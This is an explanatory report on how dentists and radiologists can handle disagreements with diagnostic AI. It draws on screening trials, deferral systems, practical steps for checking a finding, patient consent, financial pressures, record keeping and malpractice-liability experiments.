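Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI, using old mammograms from two London centres. After exclusions, the study included 45,602 women with more than three years of follow-up. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases that needed it. The results did not affect the women's care. Several of the researchers worked for Google.

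With the AI, the programme found 49.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.8% of the healthy women, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% with two human readers. The programme with AI was no worse by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The share of cancers found looks low because the researchers counted cancers discovered up to 39 months later, many of which no reader had spotted at the time.

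Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would still fall by 40%, because the AI did half of the initial readings. Calculated from their counts, the saving seems closer to a third if an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading, as they assumed. A dental practice would save less, because it usually has no second reading for the AI to replace.

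The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 (73.8%) of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall and whose cases went to arbitration. But they also overruled it for 93 flagged women who had cancer or were later found to have it.

Arbitration cancelled most of the AI's advantage in finding cancer early. Among women whose cancer was found at the next screening round, the human reader or the AI had flagged 34.0% before arbitration, compared with 12.8% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.1% and 5.5%. Human arbitrators can limit an AI's false alarms, but they may also dismiss cases where it has detected something they can't see.

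The arbitrators often had good reason to reject those flags. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 overruled cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these and only the right place in 24, and in most of the rest it had marked both right and wrong places. The arbitrators could also see many of the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and an area that hasn't changed for years looks less suspicious. A dentist would likewise have good reason to reject an AI's outline of the wrong tooth, even if the patient had decay elsewhere in the mouth.

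Panels also dismiss suspicions that human readers raise. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined Swiss interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the previous screening in 26.1% of these women and discussed it at a consensus conference, but investigated only 13.5% further. Some of the abnormalities may have been unrelated to the later cancer.

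#### Adding a third reader

The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women through real screening, keeping both human readers and adding an AI as a third. The radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a case went to a consensus conference if either radiologist or the AI flagged it as suspicious. At the conference, they could see what the AI had marked.

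Ten of the 115 cancers that the programme found had been flagged only by the AI. To find those ten, the conferences discussed 861 more cases (2,264 instead of 1,403) and recalled 149 more women (838 instead of 689), 139 of whom did not have cancer. Each extra cancer therefore took about 86 more discussions and 14 recalls of women without cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a lower-risk type, while four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

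These results show why the simple cost rule needs adjusting when the two kinds of error are unequal. An extra discussion had about a 1% chance of correcting a missed cancer and a 16% chance of causing a needless recall, so the simple rule would reject it. A fairer rule gives each error its own weight:

chance of correcting an error × harm avoided − chance of introducing one × harm caused > cost of the consultation

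The extra discussions are then worthwhile only if finding a cancer earlier outweighs 14 needless recalls and the time spent on 86 discussions. Many people would accept that trade-off for cancer, but few would for a shallow spot of decay that a dentist will see again in six months.

Lehnen and colleagues could not tell how often the panel wrongly dismissed the AI, because they counted a woman as cancer-free if the conference recommended no further tests. Cancers that appeared later would not show up in their results. The London study found such cancers because it followed women for more than three years. A dental trial would need similarly long follow-up to detect lesions that a colleague had wrongly ruled out.

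#### Choosing who needs a second reader

The strongest trial evidence supports deciding whether to get a second opinion before any disagreement arises. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI assessed each mammogram first and sent it to either one or two radiologists, who could see the AI's marks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for more than 105,000 women randomly assigned to this system or to standard reading by two radiologists.

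Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it reduced the radiologists' workload. The AI was used both to select who needed a second reader and to help the radiologists find cancers, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

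A larger British trial, EDITH, will compare several arrangements directly. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch of the £10 million study on 23 November, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun. The trial will invite nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one human expert will read every mammogram, according to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*.

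According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, the researchers will randomise whole clinic days and compare the cost of two human readers with that of using AI as the second reader or to sort cases. This should give a better estimate of the cost of arbitration than studies of old images. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations may underestimate how many disagreements people will have to resolve, which could also be true of the Copenhagen simulation.

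### Software that learns when to ask a person

Software can also learn from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to ask a person. Researchers call this learning to defer, meaning that the software defers to a human. One model makes the diagnosis, and a second model, the router, estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right about a case. If the router selects the AI, no clinician reads the image. Unlike the Copenhagen protocol, this method doesn't need a clinician's answer to decide whether to involve a clinician.

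CoDoC, a 2023 system, passes selected screening cases from an AI to clinicians. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on a similar system for glaucoma, reports that CoDoC showed this can improve accuracy and reduce workload.

Researchers have usually tested such systems on simulated human answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used real answers from radiologists who had read 324 chest X-rays with and without AI help. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone were 91.9% accurate, and radiologists with AI help reached 92.3%. A standard router, which could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%.

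The researchers then gave the router a third option of asking a radiologist and showing them the AI's answer. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the router sent 38.2% of cases to a person. They found similar improvements on two larger sets of X-rays, but for those they had to simulate the AI's answers and its effect on the radiologists. The main test also combined several radiologists' answers into one, which hides differences between individuals.

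One version of the router did just as well when it received only the name of the disease in question and no information about the image. It could not have been identifying difficult X-rays, so its gains must have come from learning which reader was best for each disease. A dental practice could apply the same idea without a router. It might rely heavily on an AI for decay between teeth, if the AI does well there, but send every suspected jaw tumour to a specialist, whatever the AI reports.

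Training a dental router would require records of the AI's output, dentists' judgments and the actual condition of the same teeth. The Copenhagen data include all three, but only for 290 patients and one kind of prediction. Sun and colleagues suspect that their standard router failed because 324 images were too few to train it.

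## Steps for handling a disagreement in a dental practice

Dental organisations largely agree that the dentist makes the final decision, but few explain how to make it when the AI disagrees. The most specific advice comes from *Don't Let the Technology Tail Wag the Clinical Judgment Dog*, a 2022 editorial in the *New York State Dental Journal*. It recommends that dentists reach their own diagnosis and treatment plan first, then obtain the AI's analysis and compare the two. If they differ, the dentist should get a second opinion from a qualified colleague. A dentist who then departs from the AI's recommendation should record why.

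This advice is close to Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, although it also covers treatment plans. A dentist who took it literally would call a colleague about every disputed spot in the enamel. The advice comes only from an editorial, and no dentist has to follow it.

### What dental organisations advise now

Dental Protection, which gives dentists legal advice and indemnity, sets out a similar procedure that doesn't include asking a colleague. Its adviser Rattan (2026), in *Top 10 frequently asked questions on AI in dentistry*, tells dentists to check the quality of the data they gave the system, review the patient's history and examination, and weigh everything as they would in any clinical decision. They should then record why they accepted or overrode the AI's suggestion. A separate Dental Protection framework asks dentists to note how any second opinion influenced the decision,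 so it treats a colleague's opinion as optional.

The Australian Dental Association's *Policy Statement 6.34*, amended in 2023, says that dentists should not use AI as a substitute for working with colleagues "where appropriate", but it doesn't specify when that is.

According to GDPUK, Dental Protection called on the UK regulator, the General Dental Council (GDC), in September 2026 to issue clear guidance on AI. That month the Professional Standards Authority announced, in *PSA and 38 health and social care regulators and registers* (2026), that it and the bodies it oversees would develop shared principles for using AI. The GDC's news from May to late November includes research on AI in dental education but no AI guidance for practising dentists, so they still seem to have no GDC rule on disagreements with AI. In the Dental Defence Union survey described earlier, 51.5% wanted clearer regulation.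 The GDC has little UK evidence to work from. Its 2025 research review, announced in *GDC publishes review of research into AI and dental service provision* (2025), covered 45 studies from 12 countries, none of them from the UK.

The international and American bodies have published on other aspects of AI. The FDI World Dental Federation's *Artificial intelligence in dentistry*, a 2024 policy statement with broad aims, explains AI and calls on dentists, researchers, manufacturers and policymakers to respond to it. The American Dental Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* presents a standard for collecting and labelling the X-rays used to test software. In February 2026 the association wrote to the US government about the investment that small and rural practices need, as ADA News reported in *ADA responds to HHS request for information on AI adoption in dentistry*. Neither the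 standard nor the letter is meant as a procedure for disagreements.

Other organisations state only who is in charge. *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (2024) describes the Academy of General Dentistry's policy that AI should never supersede or replace the dentist in clinical decisions. In *Responsible use of AI in oral health practice* (2025), New Zealand's regulator, the Dental Council, holds dentists accountable for their practice when they use AI but gives no rule on disagreement.

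### An order for the steps

Because there is so little guidance, most dentists will have to work out their own procedure. A sensible one starts with quick, harmless checks and moves on to slower, more expensive ones. The dentist can stop as soon as the remaining doubt no longer affects the treatment.

It helps to read the X-ray and note a finding before looking at the AI's marks. If the software shows them from the start, the dentist can switch them off for the first reading. After that, the steps are:

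1. **Look at the image again.** The dentist confirms that it shows the right patient and is the right way round, then views it without the outline or any sharpening. This takes about a minute and catches the simplest errors.
2. **Examine or test the tooth.** Drying the surface, touching the tooth with something cold or opening a gap between two teeth provides evidence that the software didn't have.
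3. **Take another image only if it could change the treatment.** A bitewing from a slightly different angle may separate two overlapping teeth. Repeating the same view will probably reproduce the same problem and expose the patient to more radiation. US dentists have recent guidance on choosing images from Benavides, Krecioch and colleagues (2026), in *American Dental Association and American Academy of Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology patient*.
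4. **Wait and monitor if a delay is safe.** Decay that is growing will usually show itself on a later X-ray, and a lesion that stays the same may never need drilling.
5. **Ask a colleague.** This is worthwhile when the answer could change a step that the dentist can't undo, and when an error would do enough harm to justify the colleague's time.
6. **Refer the patient to a specialist.** A specialist may have equipment or skills that neither dentist has, and can often take over the treatment.
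7. **Convene a panel.** This makes sense when the treatment involves several specialties, such as surgery followed by implants and a brace. The members should write down their own answers before they talk, so that the most confident one doesn't decide for everyone.

Dentists who are monitoring a lesion should compare the X-rays as well as the outlines the software draws on them. If the developer has lowered the cut-off for marking a lesion since the last X-ray, the software may outline one that it didn't outline before, even though the tooth hasn't changed.

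### Which disagreements should stop where

How far to go in resolving a disagreement depends on how soon and how badly the patient could be harmed, and whether the dentist can undo the treatment.

| Disagreement | How long it can usually wait | What the dentist can't undo | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay in the enamel | Months | Drilling | Monitoring |
| Decay in the outer dentine | Weeks | Drilling | A test for a cavity, then a colleague if the need for a filling is still in doubt |
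| Deep decay, no severe pain | Days to weeks | Removing a healthy pulp | A colleague or a root canal specialist |
| Suspected oral cancer | Refer promptly | Harm from a late diagnosis | A specialist, straight after the examination |

Suppose software labels deep decay as reaching the pulp and suggests a root canal, but the dentist thinks the pulp is healthy. If the tooth responds normally to cold and any pain fades quickly, the dentist can often leave a little decay near the pulp and seal the tooth. If the pulp later dies, a root canal is still possible. Removing the pulp permanently rules out the gentler treatment, so the time to ask a colleague is before removing it.

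When cancer is suspected, the dentist should skip most of the steps. Monitoring an enamel lesion for six months does little harm, but the same delay could allow a cancer to spread. A second general dentist may not be much help either. In a survey reported in GDPUK's *Dentists back AI for oral cancer risk detection in Egyptian study* (2026), most of the dentists had no formal training in oral cancer screening.

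An AI's negative result is also a poor reason not to refer. Suppose a dentist thinks a white patch has a 10% chance of being cancer, but an AI classifies it as harmless. If the AI detects 80% of cancers and correctly identifies 80% of harmless patches, the chance of cancer falls to about 2.7%. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referring is about 2%, so the dentist should still refer. These figures are illustrative, but the threshold will be low for any disease this dangerous.

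If the AI flags the patch as suspicious but the dentist doesn't find it so, the dentist should examine it again. When there is a likely harmless cause, such as a sharp tooth rubbing the tongue, the dentist can smooth the tooth and look again within about two weeks. If the patch has no such explanation, or hasn't healed by then, the dentist should refer the patient to a specialist. A hospital panel may later plan the treatment, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a panel to decide whether the dentist or the AI was right.

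### Finding a colleague and keeping their opinion independent

A dentist who works alone can arrange help in advance. Two neighbouring practices might agree to answer each other's urgent questions the same day and review the rest together once a week. The weekly batch could include some X-rays on which the dentist and the AI agreed, so the colleague doesn't know which ones are in dispute.

Remote consultation works well when the dispute is about an image. The dentist should send the original file, since a photograph of a screen can hide a faint lesion, and should protect the patient's identity. Remote consultation works less well when the answer depends on touching the tooth, but the colleague can still suggest a test for the dentist to do during the call.

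The colleague should give an opinion before seeing the AI's answer or the first dentist's. In the earlier example, a colleague who independently sees decay raises the chance that the AI's mark is real from 65% to 94%. If the colleague sees the mark first and accepts it half of the time they would otherwise have found nothing, their agreement raises the chance only to 75%. If they find no decay, the chance falls to 36%, whether or not they saw the mark first.

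A colleague who has seen the AI's answer can still be useful, particularly if they disagree with it. The dentist should record that the colleague had seen the answer and be cautious if they agree with it. If the treatment is irreversible, it may be worth asking someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

After the colleague has given an independent opinion, the two dentists should show each other everything and discuss it. The colleague can then ask why the dentist rejected the mark, or notice that nobody dried the tooth before examining it.

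#### When the colleague also disagrees

If the colleague agrees with the AI, the dentist should usually reconsider. The AI may still be right even if the colleague agrees with the dentist, so the tooth may still need monitoring. Sometimes the colleague reaches a third conclusion, for example that the decay is real but shallower than the AI labeled it. The two dentists can then work out which difference affects the treatment and choose the safest option that leaves the others open. If no such option exists and the treatment can't wait, the patient needs a specialist.

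The dentist shouldn't keep asking colleagues until one agrees. If the dentist wants to fill a healthy surface, a colleague as accurate as the general dentists in Amsterdam would wrongly see decay there 8% of the time. With up to three such colleagues, the chance that at least one supports the filling rises to 22%, assuming they err independently. If the dentist instead wants to leave a decayed surface alone, the chance of finding support rises from 28% with one colleague to 63% with three. The dentist can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand whom to ask and recording every answer.

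### What to tell the patient

Guidance differs on when dentists need consent to use AI. New Zealand's Dental Council tells dentists to explain what they will use AI for and to get consent before using it in patient care. Rattan advises getting consent before using any tool that shares a patient's personal data with a third party. He also wants dentists to explain the risk of false positives and false negatives, because patients can't give valid consent without understanding how the technology influences their care. The *Don't Let the Technology Tail Wag the Clinical Judgment Dog* editorial adds that dentists should disclose their inexperience with a tool where that matters.

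The dentist doesn't need to discuss every dismissed outline at length with the patient. But if the disagreement affects the choice of treatment, the patient should know what the AI recommended, what the dentist thinks and what would happen if treatment were delayed. The patient can then ask for another opinion.

A coloured overlay makes this conversation harder. Red on a tooth looks like damage, and patients may see the software as more objective than the dentist. The outline looks equally solid whether the software's confidence score is very high or barely above the cut-off. A patient who agrees to a filling because the tooth is marked in red may not understand what they have consented to.

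Dentists can reduce this effect by showing the plain X-ray first and pointing out what they can and can't see. They can then switch on the overlay and explain what a mark means. Using the figures from the earlier example, a dentist could explain that out of 100 marks like this one, about 65 would be real decay, but a panel of specialists would fill only about 18. Most practices won't have such precise figures for their own software, but their dentists can still explain that a mark is a reason to look more closely and doesn't necessarily mean the tooth needs drilling.

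Dentists may worry that patients will trust them less if they admit to a disagreement. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an experiment in which people took part in a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. When an AI disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the doctor as lazier and were more uncertain about them. The effect could be smaller or absent in a dental practice, because a simulated doctor is very different from a dentist the patient has known for years. If patients do suspect laziness, telling them how the dentist checked is a natural remedy. Hiding the disagreement would protect the dentist's reputation but leave the patient less able to make an informed choice.

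Sometimes a patient brings AI output to the dentist. In the Dental Protection case study *That's not what AI said*, Kemp (2026) describes a cosmetic patient with temporary veneers who sent her dentist AI-generated pictures of the smile she wanted. The dentist explained that the changes weren't achievable, and the patient replied that the AI had said otherwise. The dentist advised her to stay in the temporary veneers and see a specialist before going any further. She declined the referral and accepted a refund. The pause limited the damage because the dentist had removed very little enamel and hadn't yet fitted the final veneers.

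### When AI findings bring in money

A practice that charges for fillings can earn more by treating everything the software marks. In the 10% example, the AI alone marks 237 of 10,000 surfaces (about 650 bitewings). Filling all 237 would bring in $47,400 at an illustrative $200 each. But 83 of those surfaces are healthy, and many of the others have only shallow decay. If the Amsterdam panel would fill about 42 of the 237, roughly $39,000 of the income would come from fillings the panel wouldn't have chosen.

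Software can also serve someone else's financial interests without the clinician knowing. According to *Don’t Let the Technology Tail Wag the Clinical Judgment Dog*, US authorities fined a medical records company $145 million in 2020 over alerts designed to increase prescriptions of certain opioids. The drugs' manufacturer had paid the company kickbacks. The case didn't involve dental AI, but a dentist would find it just as hard to notice that someone had lowered an AI system's cut-off to sell more treatment.

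Insurers may have the opposite incentive, since they save money when a dentist doesn't treat. The Australian Dental Association says that third parties should not use AI to try to influence a patient's access to appropriate dental care. If the software misses many lesions, the lack of a mark on a tooth is weak evidence that a filling was unnecessary.

Employed dentists may find it harder to reject an AI finding. A practice owner might set a target for the share of AI findings that become fillings, or ask dentists to explain every mark they reject but none that they accept. *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025) lists commercial pressure, stress and fatigue among the things that impair clinicians' judgment. In August 2026, the Professional Standards Authority's *Response to the General Dental Council’s consultation on the Framework for Professionalism* warned that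 the proposed framework might need stronger expectations about financial conflicts of interest. The warning wasn't about AI, but it applies to a dentist whose pay depends on accepting the AI's findings.

Practices can guard against unnecessary treatment by keeping AI findings out of pay and sales targets, and by auditing the AI marks that dentists accept as carefully as the ones they reject. It also helps if the colleague who gives a second opinion won't earn anything from the treatment. A dentist under pressure to drill should record their own finding, ask for the employer's instruction in writing and contact their indemnity organisation. UK dental professionals can also report serious concerns to the General Dental Council, which received 138 whistleblowing disclosures of all kinds in the year to March 2026.

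### What to record and when to report an error

The General Dental Council's *Dental record keeping* (2024) describes an ideal routine record as including a diagnosis, a logical treatment plan and the patient's risk of decay, gum disease and oral cancer. Dental Protection advises also recording the name and version of the AI system, when and why the dentist used it, how its output compared with the other evidence, and what the dentist told the patient. The dentist should also record the reason for any override and the effect of any second opinion.

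The record is more useful if it also includes what the dentist found before seeing the AI's marks and a saved copy of those marks. The dentist's initial finding shows whether there really was a disagreement, and the copy preserves what the software showed in case an update changes it. For a routine enamel lesion, the written record may need only a few short sentences. Dentists who had to write a page about every disagreement would soon find it easier to agree with the software.

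Rattan advises reporting significant discrepancies through the software's feedback process. A single false alarm on a faint shadow usually isn't significant, since even good software makes such mistakes. Repeated errors of the same kind, wrong tooth numbers or a sudden change after an update are worth reporting to the maker. If a fault has seriously harmed a patient or could have, the dentist should also tell the medical device regulator. UK clinicians can do this through the Yellow Card scheme, and US clinicians through the FDA's MedWatch programme. The dentist should save the image and the software's output before reporting, and shouldn't wait for proof that the software caused the harm.

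### One case from start to finish

A 35-year-old patient with no pain comes for a check-up. The dentist, who works alone, reads the bitewing with the AI's marks switched off, notes a shadow in the enamel at the back of a lower first molar, and plans to monitor it. The AI then labels the same shadow as decay in the dentine and suggests a filling.

The dentist confirms that the X-ray is the right way round and turns off the sharpening. The next tooth partly covers the shadow, so it is hard to see how deep the decay goes. The molar responds normally to cold, which suggests that the pulp is healthy and there is no rush. Another bitewing is justified because a different angle could separate the teeth in the image, and the depth of the decay affects whether to drill. The new image shows the shadow just inside the dentine, so the AI was right about that.

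The AI's suggestion of a filling could still be wrong, since the Amsterdam panel chose to monitor about a third of the lesions at that depth. The dentist needs to know whether the surface has broken down, so they place a small elastic ring between the two molars to separate them and ask the patient to return on Thursday. At that visit, the dentist looks through the gap and sees a rough brown patch that could be a cavity or just a stain.

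The dentist photographs the patch and sends the picture and both bitewings to a colleague in another town, leaving out the AI's marks and both the AI's and the dentist's opinions. The colleague thinks there is a cavity and would fill it. The dentist then explains the disagreement, and the colleague points out a faint edge in the photograph. The dentist dries the tooth, looks again and sees a small break in the surface.

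The dentist shows the patient the plain X-ray and the photograph, then the software's mark. The dentist explains that they first planned to wait but changed their mind because of the new image and the broken surface. The patient could still choose fluoride and regular checks, but a cavity between two teeth is hard to clean and will probably grow. After hearing the cost, the patient chooses the filling.

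The record contains the first reading, the software's version and output, the reason for the second X-ray, the colleague's independent opinion and the patient's choice. The dentist opens the tooth and finds soft decay in the outer dentine, so there is no error to report to the software's maker. If the surface had been smooth and unbroken on Thursday, the dentist could have applied fluoride and booked another bitewing in six months without calling anyone.

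## Legal liability for following or overriding the AI

A clinician who overrides a correct AI may be in a worse legal position than one who misses the same problem without any AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock-jury experiments that support this, and the worry that doctors will order needless tests to protect themselves. The experiments concern radiologists and life-threatening conditions, so they are only indirect evidence about dentists.

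### What a patient has to prove

Most malpractice claims are claims of negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe three elements that US and German law share:

- **Duty of care.** The clinician was responsible for the patient's care. A dentist who treats a patient nearly always has this duty.
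- **Breach.** The clinician did something that a reasonably careful practitioner would not have done in the same circumstances.
- **Causation.** The breach caused the patient's injury.

The patient generally has to prove all three. A wrong diagnosis is not automatically a breach, because careful dentists make mistakes too. The general dentists in Amsterdam missed 28% of the lesions when they read without AI, so a dentist can overlook a faint one and still be as good as their peers. Under English law, the test is whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would accept what the dentist did, although a judge can reject professional opinion that has no logical basis.

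A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the dentist was careless. Suppose a dentist dismisses a correct AI mark without looking at it, and two years later the tooth needs a root canal. An English court would normally ask whether earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented the root canal. If 60% of such teeth would have needed one even with earlier treatment, the claim for the root canal fails.

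In the US, a lay jury often decides these questions after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint their own medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive. In England, a judge hears nearly all negligence cases without a jury.

### The four possible outcomes

The table assumes that the AI marks a spot as decay, and that the dentist either fills the tooth or leaves it alone.

| What the dentist does | Likely harm | What the patient would have to prove |
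|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct mark | None from the diagnosis | That the filling was unnecessary or badly done, or that the dentist didn't explain the alternatives |
| Follows a wrong mark | A needless filling | That the surface was healthy and a careful dentist would not have drilled |
| Overrides a correct mark | Decay grows, perhaps into the pulp | That a careful dentist would have acted on the mark or investigated it, and that this would have prevented the damage |
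| Overrides a wrong mark | Usually none | There is no injury to claim for |

A dentist who drills too early can still be liable even if the AI marked the decay correctly. The Amsterdam panel chose to monitor most enamel lesions, so a patient whose enamel lesion was filled could argue that the tooth didn't need drilling, while accepting that the decay was real.

After a needless filling, causation is easy to prove, because the drilling did the damage. Proving that the surface was healthy is harder, because the dentist has removed the part of the tooth that would show it, so the patient would have to rely on the X-ray and any photographs. Compensation for one small filling is also low, so few patients are likely to sue, even if needless fillings are common.

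When a dentist overrides a correct mark, the software may have saved an image with the lesion outlined in red. The image shows that the dentist had a warning, and the patient's lawyer will ask what the dentist did about it. But it doesn't prove a breach, since the AI may have detected something most dentists couldn't see.

The outcome in the last row depends partly on luck, because a dentist who dismisses every AI mark without looking faces no liability for the marks that turn out to be false.

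### Missed findings and mock juries

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how jurors might react to an ignored AI warning, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In the written cases, a radiologist missed a brain bleed (read by 652 people) or a lung cancer (read by 682). In both, the patient suffered serious harm and the radiologist faced a lawsuit. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the participants were members of the public.

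The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
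| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Ignoring an AI warning raised the share of people siding with the patient by 16.6 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13.5 points in the lung-cancer case, compared with no AI. The radiologist gained no clear advantage when the AI also missed the problem. The share siding with the patient fell from 56.3% to 50.0%, but that difference could easily be chance.

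The participants read a short summary and judged only whether there was a breach. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and must also consider causation. The comparison between versions is more informative than the percentages, because everyone read about the same mistake and injury.

#### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The 50% in the last row of the table is the AI's false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false (one minus the positive predictive value). Telling participants this rate removed the whole AI penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case, the share siding with the patient fell by only 5.6 percentage points, which could be chance with roughly 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two conditions and their outcomes as differing in seriousness.

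The value of this defence depends on the software. Diagnocat's false discovery rate in the Cyprus study was about 35%, so a dentist could reasonably explain that about one in three of its marks was wrong. In the 10% example, dentalXrai Pro's rate is 14%. The researchers didn't test a rate that low, and such a low rate might hurt the defence by making the warning the dentist ignored look more reliable.

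By the time of a trial, everyone also knows that this alarm was correct. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the resulting hindsight bias and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that jurors find a missed abnormality hard to excuse once someone has pointed it out to them. An enlarged bitewing with a red outline could have the same effect. The dentist's defence would need to show how the tooth looked before anyone knew the outcome.

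### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

The brain and lung cases concern findings, while the best evidence on treatment suggestions comes from a scenario about chemotherapy. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested it on 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli and colleagues repeated it with new participants in 2023 and 2024 and analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

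In the scenario, a hospital's AI recommends a dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the dose the doctor chooses harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
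| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the US participants, following the AI's recommendation raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who departed from both the AI and standard care therefore got the lowest rating. The German doctors, whose ratings matter most for courts that rely on medical experts, also rated that doctor lowest. But every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to see all the decisions as defensible.

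When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice got similar ratings in all three groups. The researchers could rule out a medium-sized difference but not a small one. If software suggests filling an early enamel lesion, a dentist who follows ordinary practice and monitors it instead may therefore look about as reasonable as one who follows the AI. A dentist who overrides the AI is in a weaker position when it recommends what most dentists would do anyway.

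All of these findings come from one cancer scenario, which presented the AI as an established hospital system. A dentist who followed a general chatbot might be judged less favorably. The German doctors worked at academic hospitals, so they may judge differently from court-appointed experts.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues later tested whether a more careful procedure protects a radiologist who disagrees with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about the same brain bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient had a suspected stroke and received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding.

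In one version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The 53% who sided with the patient are still a majority, but that share is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment without AI. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the added liability risk from disagreeing with the AI, although comparing two separate groups of participants gives only a rough idea.

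The study doesn't show why the second reading helped. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion without the AI. Dentists who note a finding before switching on the AI's marks already do both. They have to write the note at that visit, because a note written after a complaint can't show that the first reading took place.

### Treating the tooth to protect the dentist

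Baird told Penn State that these biases give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients. Doctors call this defensive medicine. A radiologist who doubts the AI can order another scan, which may be wasteful but usually doesn't alter the patient's body. A dentist who doubts the AI's mark on an X-ray can also take another image, but may instead resolve the disagreement by filling the tooth, which permanently alters it.

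The treatment threshold shows how legal worry could lead to that. Earlier, drilling a healthy tooth was twice as bad as filling a decayed one was good (H = 2, B = 1), so the threshold was 67%. Now suppose the dentist also counts the legal cost to themselves of leaving real decay untreated (L). The threshold becomes:

H/(H + B + L)

If L is 1, the threshold falls from 67% to 50%. In the 10% example, a mark that only the AI makes has a 65% chance of being real, so the dentist would now fill a tooth they would otherwise have left alone, even though the tooth and the patient's interests are the same.

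Doing this across a practice would lead to the same needless fillings as treating every mark for profit, so an auditor could find it hard to tell whether the motive was fear of liability or money. Fillings also wear out, and each replacement tends to be larger than the last.

The fear of liability may also be exaggerated in dentistry. The mock jurors read about brain damage and death, and they might be much more forgiving about a cavity that grew slightly before the dentist filled it. Monitoring a shallow lesion may let the patient avoid drilling, and it protects the dentist, who has acted on the warning instead of ignoring it. Dentists are more tempted to drill when a patient is unlikely to return, because decay could go untreated if the patient misses a follow-up.

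### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework on 29 October 2026 that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors, in the AMA's view, shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of the system's development and deployment. The framework builds on the association's recent guidance for organisations that use AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

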